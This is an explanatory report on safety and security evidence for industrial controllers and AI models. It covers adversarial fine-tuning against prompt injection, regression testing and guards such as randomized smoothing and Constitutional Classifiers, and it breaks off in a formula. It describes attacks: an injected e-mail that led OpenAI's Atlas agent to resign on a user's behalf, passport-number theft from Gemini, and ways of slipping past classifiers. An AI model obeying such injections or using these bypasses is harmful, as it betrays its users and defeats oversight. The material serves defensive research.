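Plant owners need to know which protections each device lacks before they can compensate for them, and a security certificate may not be a reliable guide. In June 2022, the security company Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a study of operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. It described 56 vulnerabilities caused by insecure design. CISA (2022) lists four main categories: insecure protocols for programming equipment, weak cryptography or broken authentication, insecure firmware updates, and built-in functions that let an attacker run code remotely. The most common type, at 38%, allowed attackers to compromise login credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal 56 OT Bugs in "Icefall" Report*.

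Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* page now lists 61 vulnerabilities in more than 100 device models from 13 manufacturers. The technology news site The Stack reports that almost three quarters of the affected product families had some kind of security certification, although Forescout thought a thorough search should find most of the problems "relatively quickly".

The figure covers only products in which Forescout found a problem, so it does not mean that three quarters of certified products are insecure. Certificates also differ in what they cover. For example, Schneider Electric lists an "Achilles Level 1" certificate for the Tricon, which is mainly a test of whether a device keeps working when it receives malformed network traffic. A controller could pass that test and still obey a well-formed command from an unauthorized sender. The findings still show that an owner should check what a certificate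 covers before leaving out a compensating measure.

Insecure design is also harder to repair than an ordinary bug. If a controller was designed to accept commands without checking the sender, the manufacturer may have to change the protocol and then every computer that uses it. In the meantime, owners can apply the basic protective measures in CISA's advisories on the OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities.

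### Connecting security to the safety analysis

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security assessment in addition to the usual hazard analysis. StJohn-Green and Wetherill point out that the standard does not define what kind of assessment to make or when to repeat it. They recommend repeating it whenever a new vulnerability makes the last assessment out of date, instead of on fixed dates.

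Engineers cannot simply add a list of attacks to the old safety analysis, because its calculations usually assume that failures are independent, that the system stays much the same over time, and that the people who work with it are honest. An attacker can break all of these assumptions at once, so the security assessment has to reconsider the hazards that the safety analysis dismissed as not credible, as well as those it included.

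Safety engineers often use fault trees to trace an accident back to its causes, and security engineers can draw similar attack trees. StJohn-Green and Wetherill warn that nobody can show that an attack tree is complete, because it depends on the imagination of the people who drew it. Engineers can claim in a safety case that the plant withstands the attacks they considered, but not that they considered every attack.

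IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), usually known as TR 63069, gives guidance on using the safety standard IEC 61508 and the security standard IEC 62443 together. It defines a security environment as an area where "all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Safety engineers can keep much of their existing analysis inside such an area, provided that security engineers keep the countermeasures working. The assumption that inputs are benign then becomes a condition that a named team has to maintain. The guidance also covers how to analyse trade-offs when a security measure would make the plant less safe.

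### Why added security can reopen the safety case

Safety certificates apply to particular versions of hardware and software. The Tricon certificate requires users to consult an official list of approved components, so an owner cannot install a security patch and assume that the certificate still applies. Approving even a modest change can take months. When the manufacturer added two modules to the approved Tricon, TÜV Rheinland's assessment lasted from January to October 2006 and included two visits to the factory. For an old product, the owner may also lack the development records needed for a new assessment.

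This caution has a practical basis, because security features can delay a controller's response. Suppose a reactor must shut down within $T$ seconds of passing its pressure limit. The safety function works only if

$$t_{\text{sensor}} + t_{\text{controller}} + t_{\text{valve}} \le T.$$

If $T$ is 2 seconds and the three steps take 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 seconds, the reactor shuts down with 0.1 seconds to spare. A security check that adds 0.2 seconds to the controller's response would make the shutdown too late, even if the check worked perfectly.

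Badly chosen security measures have also stopped equipment in practice. Weiss (2018), in *Bolting on security can have significant unintentional consequences to control systems*, lists several cases:

- Software patches meant for office computers stopped production lines at several manufacturers.
- A security tool shut down a system that supervised industrial equipment.
- A bad patch put a turbine out of action and left operators unable to monitor it.
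- A chemical plant shut down after somebody changed a default password on a protective device in an electrical substation.

The list from Weiss, a control systems consultant, shows that plants need to test routine office practices, such as installing patches and changing default passwords, before adopting them. It does not show how often security changes cause disruption, because Weiss gives no dates or locations and does not say how many changes went smoothly.

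Compensating measures often avoid part of this problem because they leave the certified hardware and software unchanged. The refinery's one-way link does not slow its safety controller, so most of the old safety evidence still applies. A gateway that carries commands to a controller needs closer examination because it could delay commands, or fail and block them.

### Adding AI to an older plant

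In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries jointly published voluntary guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It covers all plants, but several recommendations are especially relevant to old ones. The agencies note that old equipment often lacks standard data formats, and they ask owners to assess what they have, plan the integration, and test the AI system away from the working plant before connecting it.

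The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system without giving it a lasting connection back into the control network. The refinery's one-way link would meet this recommendation and would prevent an attacker who took over the AI system from using it to send commands to the old controller.

But a one-way link does not protect staff from bad advice. If the refinery used AI to predict when pumps need maintenance, an attacker who altered the predictions could persuade staff to leave a worn pump running. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature readings, and to keep the skills to run equipment without AI. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants.

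Where AI influences control, CISA and its partner agencies want a human involved in active control and a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should set thresholds for switching, such as when the AI's output is no longer accurate enough. An old safety case keeps much of its value under this arrangement, because the original evidence covers the conventional controls. But the AI system and the switch can fail in new ways, so the agencies ask owners to add these failures to their existing safety procedures, along with instructions for bypassing the AI.

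Some manufacturers now build AI into industrial devices, which may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise owners to ask whether a device can run without one, and to insist on being able to turn off the AI features. Otherwise, a technician who replaced a sensor with a newer model could give the refinery's isolated zone a second connection to the outside.

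## Retraining a deployed model against attacks

Plant owners put defenses around old controllers because changing a controller can reopen its certification. The owner of an AI model can also use adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the existing model further on attacks so that it resists them. If this works, the office assistant will ignore an instruction hidden in a stranger's e-mail even when no filter catches it. But the training changes the model's weights, so the model is no longer the one that passed the company's 10,000 tests.

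### How adversarial fine-tuning works

Adversarial training from scratch exposes a model to attacks from the start, when its weights are random. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers this impractical for large models, because developers must generate attacks throughout a training run that already needs a lot of computing. Fine-tuning needs much less, but it can damage abilities the model already has.

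Ordinary safety training also adjusts an existing model, but it typically uses a prepared set of examples to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Adversarial fine-tuning instead searches for inputs that defeat the model in its current state. The two overlap because developers often add known attacks to safety training.

Suppose $x$ is an ordinary input, $y$ is the right response, and $B(x)$ is the set of versions of $x$ that an attacker could produce. For the office assistant, $x$ might be a request to summarise an e-mail, $y$ a faithful summary, and $B(x)$ the same request with anything the sender might add to the e-mail. Let $f_\theta$ be the model with weights $\theta$, and let $L$ be the loss, which is high when the response is wrong. The aim is to find

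$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{x' \in B(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\right].$$

The maximum selects the most damaging version of each input, and the minimum selects the weights that do best against those versions. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large model, so developers approximate it with a loop. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, set out such a loop for image classifiers:

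1. Start with the weights of an existing model.
2. Take a training example $x$ and its right response $y$.
3. Search $B(x)$ for a version $x^*$ that makes the model, with its current weights, do as badly as possible.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss on $x^*$. With a step size $\eta$, the new weights are $\theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x^*), y)$.
5. Return to step 2 with the new weights, and continue through the training data several times.

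Step 4 treats $x^*$ as fixed, although the worst attack depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if $x^*$ is the worst attack. In practice the search only has to come close to the worst attack, but if the search is weak, the model is trained against weak attacks.

For images, step 3 usually means repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that increases the loss, while staying within the allowed distance. Text has no continuous values to adjust, so developers often use another language model to write an attack, observe the result and try again.

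The search for attacks belongs inside the retraining loop because each adjustment to the model changes which attacks work. If the developers used a fixed list of attacks, the model could learn to resist all of them and remain open to others. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared three attackers for training a small OpenAI model, the defender: a fixed language model, a fixed model that could test and revise its attacks, and a model that learned alongside the defender. Training against the third attacker produced the most robust defender on tests that used material kept out of training. This attacker's attacks would succeed for a while, the defender would learn to resist them, and the attacker would find new ones.

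*PIPETTE* (2026) describes it as common practice to run an automated attacker against the initial model, collect the prompt injections that work, and then train on them. This takes less compute because it runs only one round of the search, but the results then depend on how well resistance to those attacks carries over to new ones.

Developers also differ in how they teach the model to respond correctly. According to *PIPETTE*, some train the model to reproduce a clean answer, and others train it to prefer an answer that serves the user over one that serves the attacker. In a third method, the model learns from a teacher that sees the same material without the attack. With reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

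### What the training can cost

Training against stronger attacks can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. In 2020, Sanyal and colleagues reported results for ResNet-50, a widely used type of image classifier, trained with different limits on the overall size of the attacker's change:

| Limit on the change during training | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy on ordinary training images |
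|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 95.25% | 99.98% |
| 0.25 | 92.77% | 97.23% |
| 1.0 | 81.62% | 86.03% |

These networks learned from scratch, so the figures do not measure how much accuracy a model would lose in fine-tuning, but they do suggest where to look for damage. Accuracy fell on the training images too, so the networks failed to fit some of their own examples. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks tend not to fit mislabelled images, which helps against attacks, but that they also fail to fit correctly labelled images of unusual kinds. If the office assistant behaved similarly, it might still handle invoices well but get worse at some rare type of legal notice.

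Fine-tuning can also make a model forget what it learned earlier. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) says that fine-tuning on attacked text makes this worse, because such text is unlike the text the model first learned from, so the weights have to move further, and because the training usually needs several times as many steps.

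Dong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to classify whether film reviews were positive, then attacked it by replacing words in the reviews with synonyms. Under one such attack, BERT classified 38.1% of reviews correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 74.8% after adversarial fine-tuning. Accuracy rose to 77.2% when they also rewarded the model for preserving information from the original BERT, so forgetting that information had weakened its resistance to attack too.

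The losses can be much larger on tasks that the fine-tuning did not cover. CLIP is a model that matches images with text, which lets it sort images into categories that nobody trained it on. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) compares three methods of adversarial fine-tuning for CLIP, all using Tiny ImageNet, a general set of small photographs. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, all three methods cut CLIP's ordinary accuracy by at least half, from 42.55% to between 16.36% and 21.10%. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.03% to between 10.71% and 12.51%, so the model still failed under most attacks. EuroSAT may be a severe case, because satellite images look very different from the photographs used in the fine-tuning.

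Newer methods reduce the damage by keeping the model closer to its original training. Wang and colleagues penalised CLIP for drifting away from the original model's outputs. Across 15 sets of images, this improved ordinary accuracy by an average of 8.72 percentage points over an earlier method, and accuracy under attack by 4.99 points, although theirs was one of the three methods that did badly on EuroSAT. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP with its original training objective, on a million images and captions from the web. This outperformed earlier fine-tuning methods across 14 sets of images, and adding more web data steadily improved the results. They had to collect this data because CLIP's original training data is not public, and many organisations that use other people's models would have the same problem. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning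 for CLIP* (2026) still treats the conflict between accuracy and robustness as a central research problem.

### Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind used adversarial fine-tuning on Gemini 2.5, a language model that can read a user's e-mail and call other software. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how the team built the training data:

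1. They generated varied conversations in which the model used tools such as e-mail and calendars, and included invented private information that an attacker might want.
2. They used automated attacks to write thousands of prompt injections that succeeded, and inserted these into the conversations.
3. They produced a safe response to each one by warning the model not to reveal private information. A separate check removed any response that still followed the attacker, so the remaining ones carried out the user's request.

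The team then trained Gemini on these examples and added reinforcement learning against attacks. They left some tools out of the training to test whether the resistance carried over to them. The training data included e-mail, for example, but not calendar events.

The team first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against the previous model, Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved tools that were not in the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% on Gemini 2.5.

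Next, the team let the attacks adapt to Gemini 2.5. Two of the methods, TAP and Actor Critic, write attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for effective strings of random text. The table shows how often the best attack from each method stole a passport number:

| Task | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail (in the training data) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
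| E-mail | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| E-mail | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in the training data) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from about 89% to 42%. The training seems to have worked best against random text, perhaps because such text is easier to recognise. But an attacker can choose the method, and TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time on the calendar task. It needed 2,160 queries, half as many as for its best result against Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

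It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the fine-tuning, because Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability may have made it easier to attack with ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. If so, the table understates the effect of the fine-tuning.

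Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training need not noticeably harm a model's ordinary ability. Their evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1,392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard of language models, which matched other leading models at the time. This evidence is similarly limited, because the score does not show how well the model would have done without adversarial training.

Google DeepMind combined the training with a warning in the prompt, and TAP's success rate on the calendar task fell to 6.2%. The warning probably provided most of the protection, because it had limited the same attack to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0.

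### The Atlas browser agent

OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 22 December 2025) describes how the company retrained the agent after finding a new class of prompt injection.

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacker could propose an injection and send it to a simulator, which returned the full reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response. The attacker then revised the injection and tried again, several times if necessary. OpenAI hides the agent's full reasoning from outsiders, so its own attacker had an advantage over outside attackers.

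In one attack, the attacker planted an e-mail in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the e-mail during the task and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. Other attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside reports had identified.

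OpenAI trained a new version of the agent, concentrating on attacks that still defeated it, released it to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around the model. The announcement shows that a company can find an attack and ship a retrained model, but it gives no attack success rates from before or after the change, so it doesn't show how much safer users became. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

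By July 2026, OpenAI had built a stronger attacker called GPT-Red and used it to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had learned by attacking many models that were learning to resist it. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. According to OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red found successful attacks on an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human attackers.

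The same post reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the retrained model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which come in the user's own message. One type of attack imitates the model's private reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's instructions as its own reasoning. This attack succeeded up to 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested the model's general abilities and whether it refused legitimate requests, and found that neither had worsened.

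Results on unfamiliar attacks were weaker. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half of one set of attacks and tested it on the more successful half. They also excluded some data sets, and all software work by agents, from the training. On these tests, GPT-5.6's success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although errors in some tests made a perfect score impossible. When GPT-Red attacked the model directly in the competition's scenarios, which involve indirect injections, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. A safety case that quoted only the 0.05% figure would therefore be misleading about an assistant that reads mail from strangers.

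The design of the training can matter as much as the decision to do it. *SecPO* (2026) presents a model trained with a new loss function and adversarial training. The best of three adaptive attacks succeeded against it 13.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier model also trained to resist prompt injection. Without results from adaptive attacks, a supplier's statement that it has trained a model against attacks is weak evidence that the model resists them. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defences in 2025.

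### Which old test results still apply

Suppose the company's supplier retrains the office assistant in the same way. The file permissions are still valid evidence, since they do not depend on the model. The company can also reuse the 10,000 documents and the records of what the assistant should do with them. But the clean results came from the old weights, so they support a claim about the new model only if the company can show that it behaves like the old one.

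Safety certificates for industrial controllers have the same limitation. An AI supplier can replace a model much more quickly than a manufacturer can change a controller, and its customers may have no say in the timing. A company that had tested Atlas before OpenAI's update was using a different model afterwards. However, running 10,000 documents through a new model may take only hours, whereas assessing two new modules for the Tricon took months.

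The company can't rely on a comparison of average scores. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for an input that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. If $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$ are the numbers of failures on the same tests, and $n_-$ and $n_+$ are the numbers of negative and positive flips, then

$$F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}} = n_- - n_+.$$

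Two models with equal accuracy have equal numbers of negative and positive flips, but those numbers could be zero or several hundred. Suppose the old and new assistants each misfile 200 of the 10,000 documents, so both are 98% accurate. If they both misfile 120 of the same documents, the new assistant misfiles 80 that the old one filed correctly, and correctly files 80 that the old one misfiled. Accuracy is unchanged, but the company may have a serious problem if most of the 80 new mistakes involve court deadlines. Staff who have learned to check for the old assistant's usual mistakes may also miss the new ones.

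Angioni and colleagues found that resistance to attack can regress in the same way. They compared seven image classifiers, all trained to resist attacks, on 2,000 test images. Two of the models were almost equally robust, with 818 and 813 failures under attack. The published percentages give these counts:

| | New model resists | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model resists | 1,073 | 109 | 1,182 |
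| Old model fails | 114 | 704 | 818 |
| Total | 1,187 | 813 | 2,000 |

The update removed 114 failures and introduced 109, but an owner who saw only the totals would see five fewer failures and miss the new ones. Across the seven models, replacing a model with a more robust one still caused new failures under attack on roughly 2% to 6% of images.

Angioni and colleagues found these failures by searching for new attacks on each model. If they had replayed only the altered images that fooled the old model, they would have missed the 109 images for which the old model had no known attack.

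Reducing a model's regressions on ordinary inputs can worsen its regressions under attack. Across ten updates, one method designed to reduce negative flips on ordinary images lowered them by an average of 1.58 percentage points but raised the failure rate under attack by an average of 15.14 points. In one update, that rate rose from 40.65% to 84.05%. Angioni and colleagues developed a method that accounts for both kinds of regression. It reduced negative flips by an average of 1.00 point on ordinary images and 0.18 points under attack, though the overall failure rate under attack rose by 0.29 points. Later training for an ordinary purpose, such as better filing, could therefore unintentionally undo some of the assistant's protection.

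*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that regressions were also common when developers updated language models for standard tasks. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studied the addition of new categories to an image classifier and noted that negative flips typically occur near the boundaries between categories. If the company added a "suspicious" category to its assistant's filing system, some unusual but genuine e-mails might end up there.

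### What the company should test again

It would be convenient to test the new model on a small sample and rely on the old results for the rest. The arithmetic does not allow this. Let $q_{\text{old}}$ and $q_{\text{new}}$ be the two models' rates of harmful action on colleagues' documents, and $r_-$ the rate of negative flips. Since positive flips can only help,

$$q_{\text{new}} \le q_{\text{old}} + r_-.$$

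The old tests put $q_{\text{old}}$ below 0.03%. If the company re-tests 1,000 documents and finds no negative flips, the $3/n$ rule only puts $r_-$ below 0.3%. The combined bound is then 0.33%, which is worse than the 0.3% that the 1,000 new tests would have given alone. To recover the original 0.03%, the company has to re-test about 10,000 documents.

The old results can still save a lot of human work. If people judged whether each of the assistant's actions was acceptable, they don't need to judge the same action on the same document again. The company can run both models on all 10,000 documents and ask staff to review only the cases where the models act differently.

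Some documents are rare but need extra attention. If only 50 of the 10,000 are court notices, then 50 clean results show only that the failure rate for court notices is below about 6%. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* suggests that developers can compile a set of critical cases for checking regressions. The company could build one from rare and important documents, add to it over time, and reject any update that fails on it. It should keep these documents out of the training data and include some new ones each time, because a supplier that repeatedly adjusts a model to pass the same tests may improve the score without improving the model.

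The company also needs to add to the old tests, because retraining may cause problems that they were not designed to detect. An assistant that has learned to distrust instructions in e-mails might refuse a genuine request, such as a customer's request to send an invoice to a new department. The company therefore needs to test the retrained model on legitimate outside e-mails that contain requests. It also needs to search again for attacks that work against the model, covering kinds of attack and tools that the supplier left out of the training.

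These tests take time, and the old model remains open to attack until the company replaces it. If the attack is serious, the company could test the retrained assistant on the critical cases first. It could then let the assistant read and summarise strangers' mail, but not send anything in response until it has passed the remaining tests.

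## Guarding a model without changing it

A guard is a filter, detector or other mechanism that an owner places around a model without changing the model's weights. If the company guards its office assistant instead of retraining it, the model is still the one that passed the 10,000 tests. A guard also suits owners who cannot retrain, for instance because they rent the model from a supplier. Suppliers may prefer a guard too. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) points out that the provider of an image recognition service may not want to maintain, retrain and validate a second, attack-resistant model alongside the first.

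However, the old evidence covers only the model, and staff will now use the model and the guard together. A guard that blocks a genuine invoice, or alters a document before the model reads it, can cause failures that the model alone would not. Repeating the 10,000 tests on the guarded system would reveal many of these failures. The results would be easier to interpret than those for a retrained model, because any consistent new failure must come from the guard.

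### Certificates for image classifiers

Most defences against adversarial examples have been shown to work only in tests, so a better attack may still defeat them. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter a classifier's answer for a particular image. Randomised smoothing can provide such certificates for any classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) finds that it still scales to large models and datasets better than the alternatives.

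Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe the method:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value.
2. Have the existing classifier label each copy.
3. Return the most common label, or abstain if the vote is too close.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, $A$. If $p_A$ is above one half, no alteration of the original image with a total (Euclidean) size below

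$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the winner. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius $R$ is $0.5 \times 2.326 \approx 1.16$. For comparison, an attacker with a budget of 1.0 could change one pixel value across its whole range of 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced the same vote. Suppose the attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, which shifts all the noisy copies too. Among all classifiers that gave label $A$ with probability $p_A$ before the shift, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier, the probability of $A$ after the shift is

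$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is less than $R$, and any other classifier does at least as well. In the example, a shift of 1.0 would leave label $A$ with at least 63% of the vote.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the guard estimates it from a sample. Random sampling provides evidence about attacks here, unlike in the office assistant's case, because the guard adds the noise and the attacker cannot choose it. If all $n$ copies receive label $A$, $p_A$ is at least about $1 - 6.9/n$ with 99.9% confidence, a stricter version of the $3/n$ rule.

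Certification needs many copies, and even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, the certified radius is only about $3.8\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues used that many, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images this way would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method that is nearly ten times faster. Predicting a label takes much less time than certifying one. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, although the classifier abstained on 12% of images.

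### Removing the noise again

Plain smoothing works badly on an existing classifier, because ordinary classifiers cannot recognise very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training the classifier on noisy images, but that means changing a model that has already been approved. Salman and colleagues instead left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser, a second network that removes the noise, in front of it. The guarantee still holds because the proof makes no assumptions about the classifier, so the denoiser and classifier can be treated as a single classifier.

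Salman and colleagues had to train their denoisers specially. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a published diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, without any further training. *DensePure* (2022) also uses a diffusion model, but it denoises each noisy copy 40 times, in ten steps each time, and takes a vote among the results.

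Certified accuracy in the table is the share of ImageNet images that the system labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. Ordinary accuracy is given for the noise level used at radius 0.5.

| Method | Classifier unchanged? | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | Yes | 12% | 4% | 0% | Salman and colleagues |
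| Noise only | No, trained on noise | 67% | 49% | 37% | Cohen and colleagues |
| Specially trained denoiser | Yes | 60% | 33% | 14% | Salman and colleagues |
| Diffusion model, one step | Yes | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | Carlini and colleagues |
| Diffusion model, repeated | Yes | 84.0% | 77.8% | 67.0% | *DensePure* |

Some of the improvement came from better classifiers. Carlini and colleagues used one that labels 88.6% of images correctly without a guard, so the guard lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.8 percentage points at the lower noise level and by 11.5 points at the higher level needed for a radius of 1.0.

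This loss also affects the old evidence. Denoised images differ slightly from the originals, so the classifier no longer works on the kind of images used to train and approve it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, retrained a classifier on the denoised images on which it performed worst. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 62% to 74%, measured on only 100 images. An owner can therefore get stronger certificates by retraining the model, but it is then no longer the model that was approved.

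Other certificates need no sampling, but they require a different model. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents networks whose output can change only a limited amount for a given change in input, so the certificate follows from the design. An owner who switched to such a network would have to validate it as a new product.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every image, which would always receive a certificate but be useless. An image that somebody has already altered can also receive a certificate, which then protects the wrong label. The guarantee helps only if the original image would have received the right label and the attacker's change was smaller than the radius.

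Many attacks do not fit that description. Rotating or moving an image can change many pixel values at once, and the guarantee does not cover backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training) at all. Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to guide their search. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to make the vote so close that the system abstains, which would be a serious failure in a car that needs to recognise a stop sign.

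The office assistant gains little from this method, because its attackers write text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends smoothing to models that read an image and a text together. A second model sorts the answers into groups, such as harmful and harmless, so the system can take a vote. The paper also reduces the number of copies needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. But its certificates cover only changes to the image, with the text held fixed.

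### Filters on requests and answers

For text, owners mostly use filters that judge whether a request or an answer looks harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks the answer as the model produces it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is harmful and what is allowed. When a new threat appears, the company can change the list and retrain the filters without changing the model.

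*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of the classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Further testing found two ways around it. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the prompt. Such attacks made the model less capable. In one test, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another. This difference suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

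Anthropic's researchers responded with a filter that reads the answer together with the prompt. This worked better but took more compute, so they put a check that needs little compute in front of it. In the final design, that check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activations as the model writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter model, and the system then combines the two scores.

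Paid testers attacked each design to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a serious flaw if it obtained answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost of the guard | Serious flaws found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
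| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newer design clearly uses much less compute than the older one. The evidence that it also refuses less often is weaker than a comparison of 0.38% with 0.05% suggests, because Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

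The improvement in security is also uncertain. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts. If flaws turned up at random at that rate, testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. No tester found an attack on the final design that worked on all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme found such an attack on the third design in the table either, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

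The probe leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it works only with the model whose activations it learned to read. If the supplier updates the model, the owner needs a new probe and new evidence that it works. However, the probe and a separate filter share fewer mistakes than two separate filters do, which makes them more useful together because each is more likely to catch what the other misses.

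### A million requests a day

Even a small false-alarm rate matters when a system is busy. At a million requests a day, refusing 0.05% means 500 refusals and refusing 0.38% means 3,800. If each refusal takes a minute to review, one person can review 500 in about a day, but reviewing 3,800 in a day takes eight people.

Most of the refused requests will usually be harmless. Let $a$ be the share of requests that are hostile, $d$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $u$ the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The share of refusals that are justified is

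$$\frac{a\,d}{a\,d + (1-a)\,u}.$$

Suppose ten of the million requests are hostile and the filter catches nine of them. With $u = 0.05\%$, only 9 of about 509 refusals (1.8%) are justified. The owner could loosen the filter to refuse fewer harmless requests, but it would then miss more attacks.

The office assistant has an easier problem because it handles fewer documents. At a million documents a year, a rate of 0.05% would hold up fewer than two a day. But the company would have to measure its own rate, since a filter for prompt injections detects different things from a filter for questions about weapons.

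### A limit on filters weaker than the model

Filters are usually smaller and faster than the models they guard, because otherwise they would cost too much to run. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that an attacker can exploit this difference to defeat a prompt filter completely. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve.

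To make a puzzle, the attacker picks two secret prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, and reveals their product $n$, a number $r$ and a number of steps $t$. The solution is

$$r^{\,2^t} \bmod n.$$

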